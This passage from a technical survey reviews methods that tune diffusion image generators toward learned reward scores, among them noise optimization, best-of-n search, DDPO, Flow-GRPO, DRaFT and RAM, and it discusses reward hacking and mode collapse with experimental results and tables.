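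Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that the safeguard is not enough. They prove that two noises can be close together while the distributions of images they lead to are far apart, because denoising is highly nonlinear. DNO's condition is even looser than requiring the noises to be close. The noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, so a typical draw has a length of about 128, and a search can travel around a sphere of that radius without z ever having an unusual length. More fundamentally, a rule that permits all ordinary noise cannot exclude any exploit that the pretrained model sometimes produces from ordinary noise.

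MIRA instead penalizes changes in the image. Its intended objective is

r(x_0) − β KL(p(x_0 | z) || p(x_0 | z_0))

where z_0 is the original noise and later random steps make the image vary for a given z. The comparison is with the images from this one starting noise, not with everything the model can produce, so it also discourages different seeds from converging on the same picture. The divergence is too hard to compute, and Zhai and colleagues replace it with the difference between the average squared lengths of the model's score along the two sampling paths.

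In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO and MIRA each ran for 50 updates. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost entirely black images and lost the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA kept the cat. When the reward was the aesthetic score, DNO's measured drift grew steadily and MIRA's stayed near zero. MIRA minimizes this measure, so it would favor MIRA anyway, but MIRA also drifted less on an independent measure, the distance from 900 ordinary samples, which was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO.

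Human ratings mostly support the argument too. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons, although MIRA's aesthetic scores were lower. On newer models, with HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred MIRA less often, in 55.8% of comparisons with DNO on SDXL and 63.4% with ReNO on SDXL-Turbo.

These results show that constraining the noise alone does not prevent reward hacking and that constraining the image helps, but they do not establish that MIRA's penalty is the right one. Two very different pictures can have score vectors of the same length, which would make the penalty zero. Zhai and colleagues say the penalty still needs analysis to establish how closely it tracks the true divergence.

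Noise optimization isn't always the best choice either. In a test on 45 simple animal prompts, with equal running time and GPT-4o as the judge, MIRA won 24 comparisons against best-of-50 on the aesthetic score and only 17 against DAS. For brightness and darkness, where the desired images are rare, MIRA won at least 73% of comparisons against every sampling method tested.

### Realistic images that classifiers get wrong

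A method that keeps images realistic can still find a classifier's errors. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024), a paper on explaining and debugging image classifiers, does this deliberately. It keeps Stable Diffusion frozen and optimizes its inputs, including the starting noise and the prompt's representation, to raise an objective computed from a classifier's output. One objective is the disagreement between two classifiers. If one is confident that an image belongs to a class and the other is confident that it does not, at least one is wrong.

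The resulting pictures looked realistic and revealed systematic mistakes by classifiers, including ones built from CLIP. Gradient ascent on the pixels would have produced colored static. The diffusion model removed the unnatural exploits but left the natural-looking ones. The formula for the tilted distribution predicts this, because a realistic picture that a classifier misreads isn't necessarily improbable under the diffusion model.

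Augustin and colleagues wanted such pictures because they help developers find a classifier's faults. If the classifier were the reward in an image generator, the same search would return the classifier's mistakes as its best results. CLIP also underlies the aesthetic predictor and several preference scorers, so these may well make similar errors on ordinary-looking images.

### More sampling compute

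Adding denoising steps stops helping after a few dozen. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether it would be better to use the extra compute to search over noises. They tested best-of-n, which they call random search, and two local methods. Zero-order search tries a few noises close to the current one and moves to the best. Search over paths adds noise back to partly denoised images, denoises the variants and keeps those with the highest scores.

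On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues selected images by how confidently a CLIP or DINO classifier assigned them to the requested class. As the search grew, the Inception score kept improving but the images lost variety. They call this verifier hacking, but in this report's terms it is closer to mode collapse, since a search that rates images one at a time does not reward variety. The two local methods reduced the loss of variety. Following the true gradient gave no significant advantage over zero-order search, though it took more compute.

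The text-to-image experiments used FLUX.1-dev and 200 varied prompts, with enough compute for 96 candidates per prompt. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the selected images from 0 to 100 on accuracy, originality, visual quality and two other qualities.

| Scorer used to pick the winner | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
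| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting for either the aesthetic score or the CLIP score lowers the other by about 2%. Gemini's grade rises in every case, and it rises most when the three scorers are combined. The combination probably works best because an image that exploits one scorer does not necessarily do well on the other two.

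Ma and colleagues argue that the damage stays small because the selected images remain within the distribution that the model learned. Each candidate is an ordinary sample, but selection could still favor exploits if the pretrained model produced them often enough. The number of candidates also limits exploits. With 96 candidates, the KL divergence from the pretrained model is at most 3.6 nats, and an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 images would appear among the candidates for only about 1% of prompts.

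Even this mild search can lower scores on a narrower test. T2I-CompBench checks whether objects have the right properties and arrangement. Selecting for aesthetics lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting for ImageReward raised it to 0.74, so the choice of scorer mattered more than the decision to search.

Searching with a small model can also take less compute than using a larger one. With search, PixArt-Σ received a higher Gemini grade than FLUX.1-dev did without it (85.6 against 84.3), and used about 9% as much compute, including the search.

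The number of images a method generates does not reliably indicate how far it moves from the pretrained model. DNO drifted badly within 50 updates, while choosing among 96 samples on FLUX.1-dev lowered scores from other scorers only slightly. The two tests used different models, but the contrast is expected, because each gradient update builds on the last, while best-of-n cannot make an image more than n times as probable as it was under the pretrained model.

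Two papers from 2026 extend the search. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* uses its low-compute scorer for noisy images to let each particle in FK steering try several next steps and keep the best. This improved results more efficiently than adding particles. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches over prompts instead of noises. Its scorer, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, critiques the first image for its match with the request, its physical and visual quality, and any text in it. The scorer then revises the prompt to fix the faults, and the frozen generator generates a new image.

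On several benchmarks, one round of this loop matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same scorer. Wang and colleagues infer that generators can often make better images than they produce from a user's first prompt. The loop has no gradient for exploiting tiny changes in pixels, and every image is an ordinary sample for some prompt. But that prompt is the revised one, so only the scorer's critique, not the pretrained model, now keeps the image faithful to the user's original prompt.

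## Fine-tuning a model to raise a learned score

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning with universal guidance, which steers a frozen model, on the prompt "wolf". Guidance raised the average LAION aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image. Fine-tuning raised it to 6.63 after 20,000 calls to the scorer, and the tuned model then produced each image in the usual four seconds.

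Every fine-tuning method uses a score for a finished image to change the network's weights. The methods differ in whether they use the scorer's gradient or only its output, and in whether they keep the model close to the pretrained one.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

For a language model, one can compute the probability of a whole output and raise it if the output scores well. A diffusion model can reach the same image along countless denoising paths, so the probability of a finished image is too expensive to compute. Black and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each denoising step as a decision, in the framework that reinforcement learning uses for games and robots:

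- the state is the prompt c, the step t and the noisy image x_t;
- the action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1};
- the policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, is the random sampler's Gaussian p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), with mean μ_θ and variance σ_t²;
- the reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step and zero before it.

The probability of a whole path is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of its steps, and each of those is easy to compute. Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, the gradient of the average reward is

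∇_θ E[r(x_0, c)] = E[r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

The starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on the weights. For a Gaussian step,

∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)ᵀ ∇_θ μ_θ / σ_t²

The difference x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. The update moves the denoiser's prediction toward that noise if the finished image scored above average, and away from it if the image scored below average. The formula uses only the score itself, so the reward can be anything a computer can calculate, such as an object count or a file size.

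This flexibility makes learning slow. The same score multiplies the noise from every step, although many steps had little effect on that score. In *DiffusionART*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this poor credit assignment and blame it for the inefficiency of methods that learn from denoising paths.

### The DDPO update

The formula above is correct only for images from the current weights, so in principle each batch of images allows a single update. Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), gets several updates from a batch by multiplying each step's term by an importance weight,

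w_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where p_old is the model that generated the batch. The weight corrects for the change in the model since then, but it becomes unreliable if the change is large. DDPO therefore maximizes a clipped version,

min(w_t A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the normalized reward and clip() keeps w_t between the two limits. Once a step on a good path has become more than 1 + ε times as probable as before, making it still more probable earns nothing, and its gradient vanishes. The whole procedure is a loop:

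1. Generate 256 images with 50 random denoising steps each, and store the paths.
2. Score the images, then subtract the running mean for each prompt and divide by the running standard deviation.
3. Split the batch into four parts and make one clipped update on each.
4. Start again with the new weights.

Black and colleagues set the clipping range ε to 0.0001, much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. Clipping limits only how far the model moves from the weights that generated the latest batch. Those weights change with each batch, so many small updates can carry the model any distance from the pretrained model.

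The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards. The first favored images that JPEG compresses to small files, and the second favored images that compress to large ones. The third was the LAION aesthetic score. For the fourth, a vision-language model called LLaVA described the image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. DDPO raised the first three rewards more than an older method, reward-weighted regression, which trains the model on its own images with the usual denoising loss and gives high-scoring images more weight.

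To make files smaller, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. To raise the aesthetic score, it turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. Training for prompt alignment produced pictures of animals washing dishes or playing chess, and nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not directly favor that style. The pretrained model had never succeeded with some of the prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so those prompts gave no useful training signal alone. The model learned them by applying what it had learned from other prompts. The effects also extended to animals, objects and activities outside the training prompts.

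DDPO has no penalty for leaving the pretrained distribution. Instead, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated and used it for their sample pictures. Their first published numbers may understate DDPO's performance. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2024) report in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that the original results came from a faulty implementation, and that DDPO reaches an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 calls to the scorer.

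### Scoring each image against its group

DDPO needs a random sampler, but the flow-matching models that later became standard normally use a deterministic one. A deterministic step has no Gaussian probability for an update to raise, and the starting noise is the only source of variation. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding randomness to the sampler without retraining the model.

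Adding noise of size σ_t at each step would by itself spread the images out too much. A small extra movement along the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, exactly offsets the spreading:

dx = [v − ½ σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt + σ_t dw

Here t runs from 1 down to 0. Writing the score in terms of the network's velocity v gives

dx = [v + (σ_t² / 2t) (x + (1 − t) v)] dt + σ_t dw

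In the limit of small steps, the images have the same distribution as before, and each step is now Gaussian, as DDPO requires. Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a √(t / (1 − t)) with a = 0.7. With a = 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Too much noise ruined the images and left no reward to learn from.

They also generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster. The images had visible flaws, but comparing them with one another still gave a useful signal.

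The comparison comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images (24 in these experiments), and each image's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

This advantage takes the place of A in the clipped objective. For example, take a group of only four images with a mean score of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 0.374:

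| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −0.4 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 5.2 | −0.2 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.60 |

The update makes every step on image 4's path more probable and every step on the paths of images 1 and 2 less probable. Image 3 has no effect. If image 4 scored well only because of a flaw in the scorer, the update still trains the model to produce images like it.

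Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 5.40, 5.42, 5.44 and 5.50 exactly the same four advantages, so differences that may be only noise in the scorer count as much as real ones. The division also changes the strength of any KL penalty. If s is the group's standard deviation, maximizing E[A] − β KL for a prompt is the same as maximizing E[r] − β s KL. In the second group s is a tenth as large, so the penalty is ten times weaker relative to the reward. The penalty also weakens during training if the scores for a prompt draw closer together.

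Flow-GRPO does include a KL penalty by default. At each step, the tuned and pretrained models define two Gaussians with the same variance, so for a step of length Δt the divergence has a simple form:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2 σ_t² Δt)

The KL penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the fine-tuned and pretrained models. Computing it requires running the pretrained model at every training step. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04 for the two rule-based rewards, GenEval and text rendering, and to 0.01 for PickScore.

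On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95%, text accuracy from 59% to 92%, and PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31, each in a separate training run. The GenEval gain carried over to cases absent from training. Accuracy on 20 kinds of object not seen in training rose from 64% to 90%. After training on pictures of two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the score for placing objects correctly in the picture plane rose from 0.28 to 0.54, while the texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

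Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, published a very similar method in the same month and applied it to video as well as images. It uses the same kind of random sampler and the same advantages, with four main differences:

- All images in a group start from the same noise. With different starting noises, video training became unstable and the model exploited the scorer.
- The update uses only some of the denoising steps, which saves compute without hurting the results.
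- With several scorers, the method computes advantages for each one separately and adds them up, so a scorer with large units does not dominate.
- It has no KL penalty by default, because Xue and colleagues saw little difference without one.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, once for a version of the HPSv2 preference score and once for the CLIP score:

| Method | HPSv2.1, when trained on it | CLIP score, when trained on it |
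|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO (preference pairs) | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL (scorer's gradient) | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

Each column reports the score the method was raising, so the table ranks the methods by how well they optimize that score and doesn't measure whether people would prefer the images. A method can raise its score without producing images people prefer. On FLUX, a larger model, training on HPSv2.1 alone lowered GenEval from 0.66 to 0.56, while training on both HPSv2.1 and CLIP raised it to 0.69.

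According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), research on such methods has grown very rapidly since mid-2025 and now extends to speech, 3D objects and robot control.

### Backpropagating the reward

Most learned scorers are neural networks, so one can differentiate them. With a deterministic sampler, the finished image is a function of the weights, the prompt and the starting noise, x_0 = G_θ(c, z). The chain rule then gives the gradient of the reward directly:

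∇_θ r(x_0, c) = (∂r/∂x_0) · (∂G_θ/∂θ)

Clark and colleagues call this direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT). A policy gradient method uses only one number per image, the score, and finds by trial and error which changes raise it. Backpropagation computes how the score would respond to a small change in every value of the image. On the LAION aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

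Differentiating through 50 denoising steps normally means storing the internal state of 50 runs of the network. Clark and colleagues stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest when needed. They also froze the original weights and trained small low-rank matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA. Scaling down these matrices after training moves the tuned model part of the way back to the pretrained one.

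A second difficulty is that the gradient can explode. It passes through each step in turn, and each step multiplies it by a matrix. If every step stretched it by only 10%, 50 steps would make it 117 times larger. Clark and colleagues found that cutting the chain short solved this and, to their surprise, made each training step more effective as well as cheaper. The main variants differ in where they cut it:

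- DRaFT-K finishes the image and backpropagates through only the last K steps. K = 1 gave the best reward for a given amount of compute.
- DRaFT-LV also uses K = 1, but adds a little noise to the finished image several times, removes it again each time, and combines the gradients. With two such copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more compute.
- ReFL, which the makers of ImageReward introduced in 2023, stops at a random point in the last 20 of 50 steps. It scores the denoiser's estimate x̂_0 of the finished image and backpropagates through that one prediction. It learned about half as fast as DRaFT-LV.

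AlignProp, also from 2023, uses the same idea. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) groups it with DRaFT as versions of one approach, and gives the example of using AlignProp to make a model draw exactly two of a subject.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffusionNFT* that truncation limits these methods to tuning the steps with little noise, when the layout of the picture is mostly settled. Earlier steps change too, because every step uses the same weights, but the training signal mainly concerns style and detail. Consistent with this, a DRaFT model trained on 45 animal names for a high HPSv2 score gave cities, spaceships and old men the same colorful style.

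Direct access to the scorer's gradient may also make exploitation easier. Following that gradient pixel by pixel turns a picture into colored static. Fine-tuning is limited to changes that the denoiser's weights can produce, but this still leaves plenty of room for exploitation. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* includes examples of models deliberately tuned to make a classifier label their pictures of a bear, a dog or a mouse as a cat. A policy gradient is less likely to find patterns that fool the scorer, because it can reinforce only what random sampling produces, and a precise pattern across thousands of values almost never arises by chance.

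However, a model can exploit a scorer without using its gradient. When Black and colleagues rewarded LLaVA's agreement with prompts that specified a number of animals, DDPO learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. Faster training also reaches collapse sooner, whatever the cause. A fair test would compare methods that use the scorer's gradient with methods that don't, at the same reward, and ask people to rate the images. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, ReFL and DanceGRPO reached similar scores, but there were no human ratings.

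### Weighting the ordinary training loss

The newest methods replace the log-probability in the policy gradient with the negative of the ordinary training loss, so they use neither the scorer's gradient nor the probabilities of denoising steps. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this substitution in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the negative loss on an image is a lower bound on the log of its probability, up to a constant. The model then trains on its own images almost as it did on real ones, except that training moves it toward images with a positive advantage and away from images with a negative one.

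This simplifies training and reduces the resources it needs. Any sampler works, including a fast deterministic one, and only the finished images need storing. Adding fresh noise to each image several times gives several training examples from one generation and one score.

DiffusionNFT, which Zheng and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University, NVIDIA and Stanford, first converts each score to a number g between 0 and 1:

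g = ½ + ½ clip((r − mean of the group) / Z, −1, 1)

With Z = 0.5, the four images in the earlier example get 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The method then adds noise ε to the image x_0 and computes the usual target velocity, v = ε − x_0. Its loss has a positive and a negative part:

g ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − g) ‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = v_old + κ (v_θ − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − κ (v_θ − v_old)

Here v_old is the prediction of an earlier version of the model, and κ is a constant, usually 1 or 0.1. Wan and colleagues show that minimizing this loss is the same as training v_θ to match a single target:

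v_old + ((2g − 1) / κ) (v − v_old)

With κ = 1, the target for image 4 equals the ordinary training target. Image 3 leaves the model unchanged, and image 1 moves it away from the ordinary target at 80% of full strength.

The negative part is essential, since reward collapsed almost at once when Zheng and colleagues removed it. The method also needs v_old to lag behind the current model, so they update its parameters as a running average, θ_old ← η θ_old + (1 − η) θ. Training starts fast and then collapses when η = 0, which removes the lag, but is stable and impractically slow when η is close to 1.

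Wan and colleagues trace the instability to a mismatch between the velocity the model uses for sampling and the one it would learn from its own images. The target assumes the two are equal, but for a real network they differ slightly. The positive part of the loss tends to close this gap and the negative part tends to widen it. These effects cancel on average but not for each noisy image. When they used the lagging model to generate images but removed it from the target, training still collapsed. The target's pull toward a recent version of the model therefore keeps the remaining effect from destabilizing training.

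DiffusionNFT also trains without classifier-free guidance, so it starts from much worse images. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 without guidance to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO, which used guidance, needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. After a longer run on five rewards together, the model scored 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not one of the five, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance.

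Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), which Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, introduced, starts from the tilted distribution. Reaching that target exactly changes which clean images are likely, but not how a given clean image becomes noisy. The ideal velocity therefore has the same form as in pretraining, with the tilted distribution in place of p_ref. If one raises the strength of the tilt gradually, from p_ref to p_ref exp(r/β), the velocity at a noisy image x_t changes at the rate

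Cov(r/β, ε − x_0 | x_t)

The covariance runs over all the clean images that x_t could become. If the higher-scoring ones lie in a certain direction, the velocity should turn that way. The exact answer averages this covariance over the whole range of tilts, and RAM replaces the average with the value at the current model. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate 24 images for each prompt with any sampler, and score them.
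2. Subtract each group's mean score, and divide by the standard deviation of all scores in the batch, to get an advantage A.
3. Add fresh noise to each image eight times.
4. Train v_θ to match the target v_ref + A (ε − x_0 − v_θ), treating the target as fixed.

Using one standard deviation for the whole batch avoids inflating tiny differences within a single group. Because of the shortcut in the covariance, RAM does not generally converge to the tilted distribution. The two agree when the reward is weak relative to β, and also when the images are Gaussian and the reward is linear.

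Wan and colleagues show that the ideal direction for DiffusionNFT is a covariance of the same kind, so its intended change to the velocity is much the same as RAM's. The difference is that DiffusionNFT's target starts from v_old, the velocity of the recent model, while RAM's starts from v_ref, the velocity of the pretrained model. If every image in every group gets the same score, training with DiffusionNFT leaves the model roughly where it is, while training with RAM moves it all the way back to the pretrained model.

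Bergmeister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on each of three rewards. The table gives the reward on held-out prompts, with the number of training steps in parentheses. AWM (2025) is another method that replaces the log-probability with the training loss.

| Method | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 (over 5,000) | 0.92 (1,200) | 23.31 (over 3,000) |
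| AWM | 0.83 (300) | 0.97 (200) | 23.39 (1,000) |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 (900) | 0.96 (100) | 23.29 (1,400) |
| RAM | 0.97 (270) | 0.97 (60) | 23.67 (300) |

In three comparisons, RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best rewards in 50, 48 and 34 times fewer steps. On GenEval, a step took 0.66 GPU-hours for RAM and 0.70 for Flow-GRPO, so the saving in GPU time is about as large. RAM needs fewer steps partly because adding noise eight separate times gives eight examples that are more independent of each other than the noisy images along one denoising path.

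The comparison with AWM and DiffusionNFT is less certain because Bergmeister and colleagues retrained both themselves and gave AWM fewer prompts per step than its developers had used. Fast training still had side effects. Training for text rendering lowered the ImageReward score on unrelated prompts from 0.82 to 0.44 with RAM and to below −0.8 with AWM and DiffusionNFT.

Later papers treat most of these methods as variations on one procedure. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of higher expected reward and how strongly they push at each noise level. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) describes RAM, DiffusionNFT and AWM with a single weighted version of the pretraining loss.

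Wan and colleagues' method, DiffusionART, combines the two main approaches. For each prompt, it computes one direction, the covariance between the scores and the finished images in a group, and applies that direction to the noisy images the sampler visited. On HunyuanVideo, a video model with 13 billion parameters, it matched the reward levels of DiffusionNFT and a faster version of Flow-GRPO while using about a twelfth of their GPU time.

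### Training on preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO dispenses with the scorer and trains directly on pairs of images in which people preferred x_w to x_l. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models. DPO solves the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry model of human choices. Z cancels, which leaves

P(x_w preferred to x_l) = σ(β log[p_θ(x_w) / p_ref(x_w)] − β log[p_θ(x_l) / p_ref(x_l)])

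Training raises this probability for the choices people made. The model therefore acts as its own scorer, and an image's implied reward is how much more probable the model has made it. These probabilities are unavailable for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO approximates them with denoising losses, which Zheng and colleagues count as a weakness. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, which seems to limit how much the model learns. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, DPO barely improved on the original model. Liu and colleagues got better results by generating new pairs during training and using a scorer to choose the winner. This version was the best alternative to Flow-GRPO that they tested, but it could collapse with a very small β. Training without a separate scorer doesn't remove the biases in people's choices, because the model learns them directly.

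### Which methods pull toward the pretrained model

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are nearly the same algorithm with different defaults, so a method's type does not determine whether it pulls the model back toward the pretrained one.

| Method | What it learns from | Default pull toward the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | scores | none |
| Flow-GRPO | scores within a group | KL penalty at each denoising step |
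| DanceGRPO | scores within a group | none |
| ReFL and DRaFT | the scorer's gradient | none in Clark and colleagues' algorithm |
| AlignProp | the scorer's gradient | none |
| DiffusionNFT | scores within a group | none in the main algorithm, which pulls toward a recent copy |
| RAM | scores within a group | v_ref in the training target |
| Diffusion-DPO | preference pairs | p_ref in the loss |

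Flow-GRPO and RAM penalize differences between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' velocities, not directly between their images. Passaro and colleagues explain that, with the right weights, the squared difference in velocity equals the KL divergence between the two models' denoising paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between their finished images. A small penalty therefore guarantees that the distribution of images has changed little, but the penalty can be large even when the model reaches the same images by a different path. RAM does not use the exact weights, so its penalty is less closely tied to the change in images.

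Companies that build image and video generators have helped develop methods both with and without a KL penalty. Researchers at Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator, worked on Flow-GRPO, which includes the penalty, and ByteDance's Seed team worked on DanceGRPO, which omits it. We can't tell from this research which method or penalty either company used for the models it released.

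## Reward hacking seen in fine-tuned image models

Researchers use "reward hacking" for two failures of fine-tuning on a learned score. The model may exploit the scorer's errors, producing bad images that get high scores. It may also lose variety and keep producing nearly the same picture, which is called mode collapse.

An exploit is usually visible when one image is compared with its prompt, for instance as a written number where the prompt asked for animals. Mode collapse is visible only across several images, each of which may be fine by itself. Correcting the scorer would remove the exploit but not the collapse.

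Much of the literature doesn't make this distinction. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which introduced DRaFT, describes a model that converged on a single high-reward image, calls this reward hacking, and attributes it to deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena and colleagues use the term the same way but attribute the problem to the goal of maximizing average reward. *PAST* (2026) still applies the term to outputs that lack either diversity or authenticity. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) is clearer, using "semantic collapse" for images whose content becomes unrecognizable and "diversity collapse" for a loss of variety, and measuring the two separately.

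### Failures of DDPO, DRaFT and ReFL

Black and colleagues report that long training with DDPO, their reinforcement learning method, eventually destroyed all meaningful content in the images on every objective they tried. When they rewarded large JPEG files, the model produced high-frequency noise, which JPEG compresses badly. The reward measured file size correctly, but it didn't measure the other qualities people want in a picture.

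The counting failure did involve an error by the scorer, LLaVA, which rewarded the tuned model for writing the number of animals in the image. In one case, the model wrote "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. This is a typographic attack, in which text in an image misleads a vision model. Pictures with lettering are common on the web, so such an exploit need not be very improbable under the pretrained model.

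In a separate run, LLaVA judged pictures of animals doing human activities, and the pictures drifted toward cartoons. This drift is harder to classify. Black and colleagues suggest that such animals may mostly appear as cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA may recognize the content of simple pictures more easily, and only the second cause would make the drift an exploit.

A model can also start exploiting its reward on one prompt before others. In another experiment, the team trained a single model on four prompts, using ImageReward as the reward, and checked it with the LAION aesthetic predictor. Within 25,000 ImageReward calls, the aesthetic score had started to drop for "four wolves in the park", but the team saw no such problem on the other three prompts.

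DRaFT fine-tunes a diffusion model by backpropagating the reward's gradient. With an aesthetic predictor as the reward, the images improved at first and then became nearly identical. A second experiment added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, computed with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Giving this reward a large weight made the images more varied, but it also lowered the aesthetic score and made them overly stylized.

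Other DRaFT runs exploited the scorer:

- Training on CLIP similarity to the prompt raised the CLIP score, but image quality degraded after many steps.
- A model trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score sometimes drew detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple style.
- A model trained to make images hard to compress lost recognizable content and drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

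ReFL also uses the scorer's gradient. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2.1 preference score. As the score rose, the model began to draw similar faces and to add the same spots of light to backgrounds. Both changes reduce variety. The spots are also an exploit, since the original model did not produce them and they raise the score without improving the picture.

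Sorokin and colleagues then compared ReFL with their own method, ImageReFL, which uses the original model for the early denoising steps. Twenty participants cast 4,800 votes in the whole study, comparing rows of images made for the same prompt. The last two columns give ImageReFL's win rate against ReFL.

| Model and target score | Target score, ReFL | Target score, ImageReFL | More varied | More attractive |
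|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 37.80 | 37.00 | 74% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 23.55 | 23.54 | 74% | 73% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 39.31 | 37.00 | 69% | 72% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 24.71 | 24.60 | 77% | 69% |

ReFL's images were less varied in all four settings. On SDXL with HPSv2.1, they scored higher on the target but people usually found them less attractive, so part of the extra score probably came from exploiting the scorer. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same target, people slightly preferred the look of ReFL's images, so the main problem there was lost variety. The votes don't fully separate exploiting the scorer from losing variety, because people may find a row of near-identical pictures less attractive.

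### Newer models and larger scorers

Different scorers produce different visible failures. DRaFT models trained on HPSv2 became more colorful and less photorealistic. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which studies models that fill in missing parts of images, finds that PickScore gives higher scores to dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colors. The model tuned with the scorer in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) added unrequested people to scenes and drifted toward anime. Rule-based rewards can also be hacked. *GARDO* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO raised a text-recognition reward while degrading image quality.

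Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both failures on FLUX.1-dev in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the model with HPSv2.1 as the reward and tested it on GenEval and a new benchmark, DivGenBench. DivGenBench has 3,200 prompts that name particular kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and tones, and it measures how much of that range appears in the images.

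| Model | HPSv2.1 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Coverage of artistic styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.240 | 1.67 | 0.66 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.241 | 1.66 | 0.52 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.239 | 1.70 | 0.52 | 0.044 |

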